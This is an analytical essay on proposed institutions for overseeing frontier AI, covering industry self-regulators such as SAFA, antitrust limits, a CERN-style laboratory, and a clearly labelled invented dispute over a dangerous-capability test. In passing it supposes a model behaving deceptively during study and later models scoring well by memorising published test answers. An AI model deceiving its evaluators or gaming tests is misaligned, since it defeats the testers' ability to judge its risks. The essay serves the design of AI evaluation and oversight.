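Newer proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA and its predecessors have relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and discipline or expel members (Cato Institute, 2026). A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews the rules and makes the final decision on important matters. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. In these bodies, membership is compulsory, the industry pays, and a government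 agency can overrule the regulator.

Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, first proposed such a body for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea as a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Its board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Audits against common standards would begin once the FARO had written some.

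Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious version on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a federally supervised body that would itself test the most capable models, together with government agencies and national laboratories. Companies would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could tune a model to pass. If necessary, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

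Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration seemed interested. It had been dealing with new models case by case, and Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Within days of Hassabis's essay, news broke that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which tests the regulator would require or who would pay for it.

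### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government's plan stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

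Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing an AI safety standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies shorten to SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

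According to 李, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a company releases a model
- writing rules for how companies report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit a company or a model

The working group had also listed candidates for the top posts. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, among the possible scientific advisers, but adds that the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. Barnes would bring experience of testing these companies' models, but because METR audits them, SAFA would need a rule keeping her out of decisions about which auditors qualify.

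By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had opened, but the companies had made a related promise. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the one-page document sets no penalty for ignoring it.

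The accord could still help SAFA, because six companies have now promised to use independent auditors and somebody has to decide which auditors qualify. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a new regulator.

### What the founders have not settled

SAFA would need to define "frontier developer" to determine who must follow its rules. Google suggests starting with any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, then switching to a test of what models can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Google admits that a computing threshold is a poor measure of risk. A developer with efficient methods can build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold, and inefficient training can push a harmless model over it.

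Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmarks, which the standards body would choose and update. This follows the risk more closely but lets the body's members choose their competitors' obligations. Thomas would let the supervising agency set the threshold, because established companies have an interest in where it falls. SAFA has no supervising agency. 李 reports that SAFA would write the benchmarks itself, and that its founders did not expect Meta or most developers of open models (which anyone can download) to join the first round of evaluations. These developers' models could still come under SAFA's standards if they became capable enough.

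The founders also disagree about testing. The US government already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which took part in some of the international exercises. Some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources and want SAFA to add its own tests. Others would presumably leave the work to CAISI, which has no commercial interest in the result. Two testers would provide a check on each other if they agreed on a method beforehand. Otherwise, a company could quote whichever result it preferred.

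Enforcement is the biggest gap. Stan found no account of what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. A private body can expel a member or publish the breach, but neither stops the company from releasing a model. SAFA would copy the structure of FINRA, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and SAFA would have no such law behind it.

### Antitrust law

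American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models, a court might treat the agreement as three rivals limiting what they sell, whatever their motives. Agreeing on shared methods for testing models carries less legal risk, because courts usually accept technical standards that help buyers compare products.

Competitors can break the law by rigging a vote on a safety standard. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code, arguing that it was a fire hazard. They recruited new members to the association that wrote the code and brought them to its annual meeting, where the proposal to include plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt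 the steel companies from antitrust liability.

A body whose founders sell closed models and whose standards might exclude open ones should take that case seriously. A 2004 US law gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust damages if their procedures are open and balanced and include an appeals process, but it does not protect the companies taking part. An organisation through which three companies write rules for the whole industry, with no published appeals process, might struggle to qualify.

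Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. Both protections require government action, so a purely private SAFA would have neither. It could start with tests, incident reports and auditors' qualifications, but the slowdown Hassabis mentions would be legally much riskier.

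### The objections and the replies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for AI guardrails, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The dispute, he wrote, "is over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta and Cohere have commercial reasons to object because they compete with the body's three founders, but Gomez could still be right about the incentives.

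Others doubt self-regulation in general. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical. Google would send national-security risks to the new regulator and mostly leave everyday harms to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects to this division, arguing that Google is helping to define which problems deserve special attention. 李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

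Supporters reply that a government regulator would be too slow and unable to pay enough to hire good engineers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges that critics call such bodies opaque and unaccountable, but defends one for AI because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking. Hassabis would give open-source developers representation on the board and exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier.

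Thomas also argues that careful design can prevent the industry from controlling its regulator. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so industry governors who vote together need only two public governors to reach a majority of 12. Thomas would keep a similar balance, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones, and have companies elect the industry governors jointly so that no single firm controls a seat. New independent governors would need the support of a majority of each group. This should produce governors both groups respect, but on a board of FINRA's size it would also let five of the ten industry governors block any independent candidate they expected to be strict.

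He expects rivalry to help with enforcement. Each rule costs some companies more than others, so a competitor will usually want the regulator to apply it. This is plausible when one company breaks a rule that the others follow. It is less likely to work when all the members would save money by ignoring the same rule.

The supporters' case is strong for the body Thomas describes, which is backed by law and by an agency that can write the rules if the industry won't. The case is much weaker for SAFA as its founders planned it in September, because most of the safeguards against capture that supporters cite depend on the government, and SAFA would operate without government involvement.

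Thomas's version would not give Gomez everything he wants either, because foreign companies would have to obey the rules without voting on them. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules and that foreigners can't get the security clearances needed for some tests. Those are good reasons to exclude a Chinese company from secret tests of hacking ability, but less convincing reasons to deny a Canadian company any vote on how to report an incident.

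### When a company disputes a test result

Proposals for a joint AI safety institution differ greatly in how much they provide for disputes over test results. For example, testers might conclude that a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and its developer might reply that they misread the model's answers.

| Proposal | What its text provides |
|---|---|
| Google's FARO | The company can respond to an audit's findings and plan corrections before the auditor finishes the report. Nothing on disputed science |
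| Hassabis's standards body | Independent experts on the board, and tests revised perhaps every quarter. No procedure for a disputed result |
| SAFA | No published procedure by early December 2026 |
| Thomas's regulator | Negotiation, then formal adjudication, then appeals to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court |

Google's right of reply is sensible, since an auditor may have misunderstood something. But auditors would send their final reports to the FARO in confidence, so outsiders would not learn whether a company had objected or the auditor had changed a finding. Despite its redactions, METR's agreement with Anthropic did let METR tell the public where it disagreed.

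Only Thomas lays out a full route for appeals. He would also separate the staff who design tests from those who enforce the results, so that test designers would not judge complaints about their own work. But as an appeal advances, the people deciding it would have less scientific expertise. Thomas wants board members with judgement and political skill rather than famous scientists, and a federal judge is better able to decide whether the regulator followed its rules than whether a model can help with a weapon. The route would produce a decision that binds the company, which is necessary if a release depends on it, but would not require anyone to rerun the disputed test.

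### A laboratory owned by states

Supporters of a shared laboratory are concerned that a few companies own the computers and models needed for much of the most important safety research, and decide which questions to study. Governments could build an alternative by pooling their money, as European states did when they founded CERN after the Second World War.

In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and help Europe catch up with American and Chinese companies. Allied countries outside the EU could take part. The think tank estimated the cost at up to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for computing. That is nearly €12 billion a year, roughly eight times CERN's annual budget, and the total is about 58 times the Human Brain Project's funding.

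A laboratory that aims both to study safety and to build a competitor to the American models will sometimes have to choose between the two. If its scientists found that a new model behaved deceptively, the safety researchers might want six months to study it, while members who had paid for a competitor might want it released. The Human Brain Project had a similar mixture of aims, and the scientists who preferred one of them controlled the money.

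*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, describes an "AI Safety Project" that would avoid this conflict by doing only safety research. It would have large computers and leading researchers, but would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that build them. Unlike CERN, whose members are states, it could also involve companies and civil society groups.

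The AI Safety Project would be cheaper than a laboratory that trains its own frontier models and would not add another competitor to the race. But like METR now, it would depend on companies for access, which they can refuse. Ho and his co-authors also worry that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence models during development.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits of its work and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. This would remove the commercial race and the problem of access, but nobody outside the consortium would have the means to check its results. A similar worry led particle physicists to insist on two detectors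 at the same collider.

The proposals also differ on secrecy. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. MAGIC would be highly secure, since a stolen model could do great damage. The AI Safety Project would fall between the two. It could publish a method for detecting deception in a model, but companies would be very unlikely to give it access to their models if it published how those models worked. Any AI laboratory would have to keep some of its work secret, so outside scientists could check less of it than they can of CERN's work.

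Neither 2023 paper describes in detail how members would vote or what should happen when their scientists disagree. Copying CERN would not solve this, because CERN runs the accelerator while the collaborations that run the experiments govern themselves. An AI laboratory might own the computers, employ the researchers and choose the projects, which would give its director far more power than CERN's has.

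### What governments have done so far

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that there should be national and international standards. Governments could inspect companies or share a research laboratory without doing both.

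The EU has used the CERN comparison freely. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources much as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies as well as scientists would train AI models, and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI".

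In November 2025, the Commission launched a €107 million pilot for researchers called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It coordinates money, computing power and data for scientists who develop AI or use it in their own fields. That is useful, but its budget is about 0.3% of the sum in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, and RAISE is a network rather than a single laboratory. Its main purpose is to advance science, and it has no power to inspect companies.

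### Laboratory or treaty first?

Some people who want governments to slow AI development see a shared laboratory as a distraction. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe one campaign for a slowdown, Team Human, which demands an international agreement. Critics of a shared laboratory argue that the main danger comes from companies and countries racing to build more capable systems, and that a new laboratory would not make any of them stop. In their view, only a treaty could do that, and only if inspectors could verify compliance. They add that governments have limited time, money and goodwill for AI, and that a laboratory would let officials announce something impressive without restraining anyone. It might also speed up the race by training another frontier model.

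Nuclear history offers some support for both sides. CERN, founded in 1954, did nothing to slow the arms race, but that was never its purpose. It also did not prevent governments from setting up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, in 1957. Some European states took part in both. The two institutions had different purposes, and governments could set up either one without waiting for the other.

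A laboratory could also make a treaty easier to enforce. Inspectors would need ways to tell what a data centre is computing, whether a company has hidden a training run and how capable a finished model is, all without stealing trade secrets. Nobody has a complete solution, and a government may hesitate to sign a treaty if it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating. Researchers from several countries could develop and test inspection methods together, which might make their governments more willing to trust the results.

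This answer works well for something like the AI Safety Project but less well for the European plan. A laboratory that spends most of €35 billion on computers to develop its own models would compete for the money and attention that a treaty needs, and would give its members a stake in continuing the race. MAGIC's supporters accept the objection in part, since their laboratory depends on a worldwide ban on its competitors. But their paper explicitly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, the questions that people calling for a treaty most need to answer.

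## Which rules carry over to AI safety, with a worked dispute

Most plans for a joint AI safety institution don't specify what would happen if a company disputed a test result. Older collaborations have rules that could be adapted for this, but the famous collaborations are a biased sample. Historians and journalists write about projects that made a great discovery or whose members fell out in public, and seldom about those that did ordinary work without much trouble. Studies of larger samples give a better idea of what usually causes conflict and how much the conflict matters.

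### Fifty-three collaborations

In 1989 the American Institute of Physics began a decade-long study of projects involving at least three institutions, mainly to help archivists decide which records to keep. The researchers interviewed more than 450 people from nearly 60 collaborations, in fields from particle physics and astronomy to medical physics (Warnow-Blewett, Genuth and Weart, *Documenting Multi-Institutional Collaborations*, 2001).

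The sociologists Wesley Shrum and Ivan Chompalov and the historian Joel Genuth then coded the interviews to compare 53 of the projects statistically. They left out some projects that ended before receiving any resources, according to a review of their book in American Scientist (2008), so the sample includes too few early failures. They had complete data on organisation for 46 projects, which they grouped statistically into four types.

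| Type | Rules and authority | Scientific leader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly structured | Formal contracts, several levels of authority | Yes | Rival universities building an observatory |
| Semi-structured, no scientific leader | Formal contracts, collegial management | No | Organisations sharing an accelerator's intense light to study materials |
| Semi-structured, unspecialised teams | Less formality, strong central authority | Usually | Several countries combining satellite data on the climate |
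| Low-structured | Mostly verbal agreements, little hierarchy | Yes | Most particle physics experiments |

Particle physics was the only field whose collaborations had a style of their own. They controlled almost everything, including who could publish what, yet made decisions by open argument. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues think this worked because physicists needed detectors that no university could build alone, and because an accelerator laboratory would not give them time on its machine until they had a credible plan. *The organization of scientific collaborations* (Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum, 2002) concludes that nobody should generalise from particle physics to other collaborations. That warning applies to proposals for a "CERN for AI", although the sample predates ATLAS and CMS, which have far more committees and written rules.

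The observatory is a closer match for AI companies. Universities that had competed with each other wanted a telescope that none of them could afford. They set up a corporation to build it, fixed everyone's payments by contract and gave each full partner three seats on the board. A project manager made the engineering decisions, and a committee of astronomers chose the instruments. The participants still argued fiercely about the design. But one astronomer, who thought the wrong side had usually won, called the lines of authority "clear and unambiguous" and said the arrangement worked fine.

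Scientists on the satellite project disagreed about which algorithm should turn raw images into climate data, so they agreed to try several on the same images. Some teams could process only a single image while others could handle the full set, so the organisers placed each small task inside a larger one to keep the results comparable. The contest produced no clear winner. According to one critic, the scientist who ran the central processing site decided that his own algorithm was as good as anybody's and used it. Some colleagues resented this, but he kept improving the method with other people's ideas, and the site gave everyone the corrected raw data so that they could try their own algorithms. AI safety institutes also have very unequal resources, and they could copy both the nested tasks and the shared data.

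### Trust, conflict and success

Rival companies are unlikely to trust each other much, and the larger sample suggests they may not need to. In *Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations* (2001), Shrum, Chompalov and Genuth found no relationship between trust and performance, though projects with more trust had less conflict. Trust was no higher in projects whose members already knew each other. In their later book, *Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (2007), they argue that formal rules reduce the need for trust and protect the independence that scientists value.

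The American Institute of Physics' *AIP Study of Multi-Institutional Collaborations Phase III* has the most detailed published figures, which cover 23 of the projects. Participants had a high degree of trust in other researchers in every project that decided by consensus, but in only a third of those that decided hierarchically. Researchers clashed with management in 38.5% of the projects that separated scientific from administrative authority, which works out to five of 13, and in none of the other ten. If the five conflicts had fallen at random among the 23 projects, all five would have been in the group of 13 about 4% of the time.

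This is weak evidence. The researchers compared dozens of characteristics with several outcomes, so a few gaps of this size should appear by chance, for the same reason that ATLAS found a bump at 750 GeV. Larger projects were also more likely to divide authority, so their size, rather than the divided authority, may have caused the conflicts.

The institute suggests that the common factor in the projects with the most conflict and stress could be that teams checked each other's results. Yet one group of these projects, in which independent teams chose their own topics, also rated itself the most successful. An organisation that exists to check AI companies' results should therefore expect quarrels, and shouldn't treat them as a sign that it is failing.

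"Successful" here usually meant only that participants said so. Turner (2008), a space scientist who reviewed the book for Physics Today, notes that participants gave the best ratings to projects with uncertain early funding that kept their data to themselves. The projects reported to have the best reputations among other scientists were international, with many member organisations and a strong hierarchy. Turner thinks these findings "probably say more about human nature" than about success. Neither measure shows whether a project's results were correct, which is what matters most in a safety test.

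### How a decision turns into open conflict

Disagreement is normal in a large project, and most of it never becomes a public fight. *Who gets what, when, and how?* (Rüland, 2024) proposes a model of how some of it does. In this model, a fight starts with a decision, made or about to be made, on something central such as a site, a budget or a scientific approach. Some people see the decision as a threat too serious to ignore or an opportunity too good to miss. They use their money, reputation and contacts to build a coalition, sometimes with allies from outside science. They then break the usual conventions, and the two sides openly try to block each other.

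Rüland tested the model on three cases: the Human Brain Project, the experimental fusion reactor ITER, and the Thirty Meter Telescope in Hawaii. In December 2003, ITER's partners met near Washington to choose between a French and a Japanese site. During a break, the United States persuaded South Korea to support Japan, which left the six partners split three against three. European officials suspected that the Americans were rewarding Japan for its support over Iraq. The following month, the US energy secretary broke diplomatic custom by publicly praising the Japanese site while visiting Japan, and France threatened to build the reactor by itself. In the telescope case, opponents who considered the mountain sacred blocked the road to the site on the day of the groundbreaking ceremony.

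Conflict took months to develop at ITER, where the decision was still pending, but only days or weeks in the other two cases, where the leaders had already decided. Rüland advises managers to bring in a neutral mediator as soon as they see coalitions forming, before outsiders join in. The advice is sensible, but Rüland chose only cases in which open conflict broke out, so the study can't show how often coalitions dissolve without help.

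If this model of disputes is right, a fight will start only when a high score on a dangerous task is about to block a product, and the company will then be able to call on politicians and investors for support. The parties should therefore choose a mediator and agree on the consequences of a result before anyone runs the test.

### Where the analogy could break

AI companies own the models they study, so they have a power over their partners that astronomers, who all share the same sky, do not. A company can refuse access to a model or black out parts of a report, as Anthropic did with METR's. Celera had similar control over its genome data, and the public scientists never found a way to make it share them. A vote of the members would not be enough to secure access, so testers need a contract, signed before the test, that states which version of the model they will get, for how long, and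 what they may publish if they disagree with the company.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A physics paper explains how to repeat the experiment, but the same detail about a test on weapons or hacking might help someone commit a crime. None of the science collaborations faced this problem to the same degree. LIGO kept its discovery quiet for a few months to finish checking it, and Celera withheld data to make money. The open checking that the IPCC and the Human Genome Project relied on can therefore cover only part of the work. For the rest, a second team with security clearance would have to repeat the checks in private. A company could also cite danger to hide an embarrassing result, so somebody outside the company should examine each thing it wants to withhold.

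Disputes about AI models also need to be settled quickly. Physicists have been able to argue about LSND's neutrinos for three decades because neutrinos don't change. A company may replace a model within months, so a slow investigation could finish after people have stopped using it. The International AI Safety Report deals with this by publishing every year, but a dispute over a release needs an answer in weeks. The testers also need a stored copy of the disputed version, or nobody can repeat the test. Agreement on a method is more useful than agreement on one score, because the same argument will come up again with the next model.

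A group that leaves ATLAS loses access to the detector. AI companies have no shared machine to lose, and the richest can buy their own computers. The Human Genome Project and the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative had no shared instrument either, but their members had other reasons to stay. Funders held the genome project together by threatening to stop grants, and the muon theorists needed a single prediction that experimenters would accept. A testing body for AI could give companies a similar reason to stay, such as a certificate that governments and large customers insist on. Without that or a legal requirement, it can enforce only the rules that companies would follow rather than quit.

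Finally, a test result may cost a member a great deal of money, whereas a physicist whose claimed particle turns out not to exist mostly loses pride. The stakes were also higher for the laboratories that the Human Brain Project cut, the countries that wanted to host ITER, and the governments that removed awkward findings from IPCC summaries, and people fought harder than they would have over a purely scientific question. Such stakes make blind analysis more valuable in AI testing than in physics, because both sides can agree on a fair method only while they don't know which of them it will hurt.

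### An invented dispute: 12 successes or 31?

The following dispute and its numbers are invented. A company and a government institute test the same AI model on a dangerous task, breaking into a simulated power company's network. They have agreed that the company may put the model on general sale if the model succeeds in no more than 20 of 100 attempts. The company counts 12 successes and the institute counts 31.

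They should first ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, the best estimate of it would be 43 out of 200, or 21.5%. The calculation is then:

standard error of the gap = √(0.215 × 0.785 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.058

z = (0.31 − 0.12) / 0.058 ≈ 3.3

The gap divided by its standard error gives a z value of 3.3, which physicists would call 3.3 sigma. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 900 tries.

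This assumes the attempts are independent. If each team had instead written ten prompts and used each ten times, attempts with the same prompt would tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, each team would have little more than ten independent results, and z would fall to about 1 (3.3 divided by √10). But the teams used a different prompt for every attempt, so chance is an unlikely cause.

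Averaging the results would be a mistake because the average, 21.5%, is just over the limit and would decide the matter by accident. The muon theorists refused to average conflicting measurements for a similar reason.

### Finding the source of the gap

The teams confirm that they tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched on. The remaining possible explanations are that the institute was better at elicitation or that it graded more leniently. To tell these explanations apart, each team grades the other's transcripts as well as its own.

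| | Company's grading | Institute's grading |
|---|---|---|
| Company's elicitation | 12 | 15 |
| Institute's elicitation | 25 | 31 |

Switching to the institute's elicitation adds 13 successes under the company's grading and 16 under the institute's, an average of 14.5. Switching to the institute's grading adds 3 or 6, depending on whose elicitation is used, an average of 4.5. Elicitation therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 19-success gap. Both teams graded the same transcripts, so they can read the ones they disagree about together. If the top row had been 12 and 28, the dispute would have been about the definition of success, and better prompts would not have helped settle it.

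The teams also run each other's prompts on their own equipment. If the institute gets about 12 successes with the company's prompts, the teams can rule out a fault in the company's test environment. Government testers ran into such faults in their 2025 exercise.

The institute now has the stronger case, because a limit on dangerous ability should reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model. But the company reasonably objects that some of the institute's prompts, which experts wrote, may have given away part of the solution. In that case the 31 successes partly measure the experts' skill.

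### A blind rerun

A new test can answer the objection if both sides accept its rules beforehand:

1. The company gives a stored copy of the model to a third party, such as another country's institute, that took no part in either test.
2. The two teams agree in writing on the prompts, tools, computing budget and grading rules, and on what makes an attempt invalid. They may adjust the prompts on practice versions of the task, but not on the versions in the final test.
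3. The third party writes 400 new versions of the task and has the model attempt each one once.
4. Graders from both teams read the transcripts in random order. The third party mixes in some old transcripts whose correct grade it already knows, a small-scale copy of LIGO's blind injections. Nobody sees a running total.
5. Both sides sign a statement of what each result would mean.

With 400 attempts and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 2 percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400)), half what it was with 100. The two sides agree that 24% or more puts the model over the limit and 16% or less clears it. A result in between would require more attempts.

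The model succeeds 108 times, or 27%, which is 3.5 standard errors above the limit. The institute measured 31%, so its original prompts may have raised the success rate a little, but not enough to change the outcome.

The company accepts the count but disagrees about what it means, arguing that few criminals could match the institute's experts. The final report gives all three results and the crossed table, along with the company's objection in its own words. The company also has to state what evidence would change its mind, as the consciousness researchers had to before their experiment. It might propose a trial in which ordinary programmers try to use the model for the same attack. The prompts stay secret, and a reviewer with clearance confirms that they match the published description.

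Recorded dissent of this kind lets the company defend its reputation without suspending the result. The rerun can't show whether 20 was a sensible limit. That depends on how much risk people will accept, and governments would have to decide it.

### What happens in the meantime

The rerun might take a month, and somebody has to decide whether the company can sell the model in the meantime. Physicists keep the accepted theory until the evidence against it reaches five sigma, which protects them from announcing discoveries that aren't real. In a safety test, the same rule would wrongly favor the company. If the limit is 20 successes in 100 attempts, one sigma is 4 successes, so testers would need 40 successes to show at five sigma that a model was over the limit. A model with a true success rate of 35% would pass about five times in six.

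A better default would let the company keep using the model internally and with customers it has vetted, under extra safeguards, but not release it more widely. Caution makes sense when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

Here p is the probability that the institute is right, H is the harm from releasing a model that is over the limit, and D is the cost of delaying one that isn't. If the institute is as likely to be right as wrong, delay is the better choice when H is greater than D. If it has one chance in ten of being right, H has to be more than nine times D. A month's lost sales is a small loss compared with an attack on the power supply. Caution matters even more for a model that anyone can download, because the company could never recall it.

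The company also controls access to the model. If it could sell the model during the dispute, it would have an incentive to prolong the dispute. A cautious default removes that incentive but may tempt the institute to delay, since it loses nothing by being slow. The rule therefore needs a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the institute misses it, an outside panel should decide whether the restriction continues.

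This rule will delay some safe models. A model with a true success rate of 15% would succeed more than 20 times in 100 attempts about 7% of the time. If either of two testers can trigger the restriction, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 13%, and every additional tester raises it further. Running 400 attempts from the start would cut each tester's false-alarm rate to well below 1% and would probably delay a company by less than a month.

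### Who signs the report

Disputes about authorship, data and priorities need rules too. For authorship, only people should sign a joint report, and each should sign for a stated part of the work. A public statement should list what each AI system did and which version did it.

A company might prefer to list its model as an author, so that readers would know where the ideas came from. Or it might publish under the company's name alone, in which case readers would know who is responsible but not which people and which model did the work.

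In a safety report, responsibility matters more than credit. Scientists can take their names off a paper, as many did at CDF, and those who leave them on will lose standing if the result is wrong. A model has no such stake, and its developer may have withdrawn it before anyone finds the mistake. Readers also need to know whether a company used one of its models to grade another's answers, and listing the model as an author would not tell them that.

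The drawback is that people would have to vouch for work they didn't do. If an AI system wrote the test, ran it and analysed 400 transcripts, the person who signs may need weeks to check it properly, or may not check it at all. The author list would also understate what the system contributed, so the public statement has to be specific.

### What the testers release, and what they study next

Testers should publish their scores, methods and harmless records within 30 days of finishing a test. They should list everything they hold back, and an outside reviewer should confirm that each omission is justified and doesn't change the conclusion. METR came close to this in its report on Anthropic by stating which evidence it could not discuss.

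Members will probably resist, since the scientists in the larger sample felt more successful when they kept their data to themselves. The threat of losing a grant would not sway a rich AI company, but a testing body could refuse to certify any model whose results the company wouldn't let it publish. The main drawback is that published questions end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorized the answers. Testers would have to keep some questions secret and regularly write new ones.

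When a collaboration sets priorities, nobody should vote on a decision that could benefit their own employer. This rule would have prevented the worst of the Human Brain Project's troubles, and it would stop a company from steering testers towards risks that its competitors handle badly.

Such a rule excludes many of the people who know most about the next generation of models. The remaining members might spend a year on a risk that the companies have already dealt with, or miss one that engineers can see coming. Company scientists should therefore be able to submit written evidence, and the voting members should have to reply in writing, as IPCC authors do to their reviewers. That would take time, and a company could still keep its most useful knowledge to itself.
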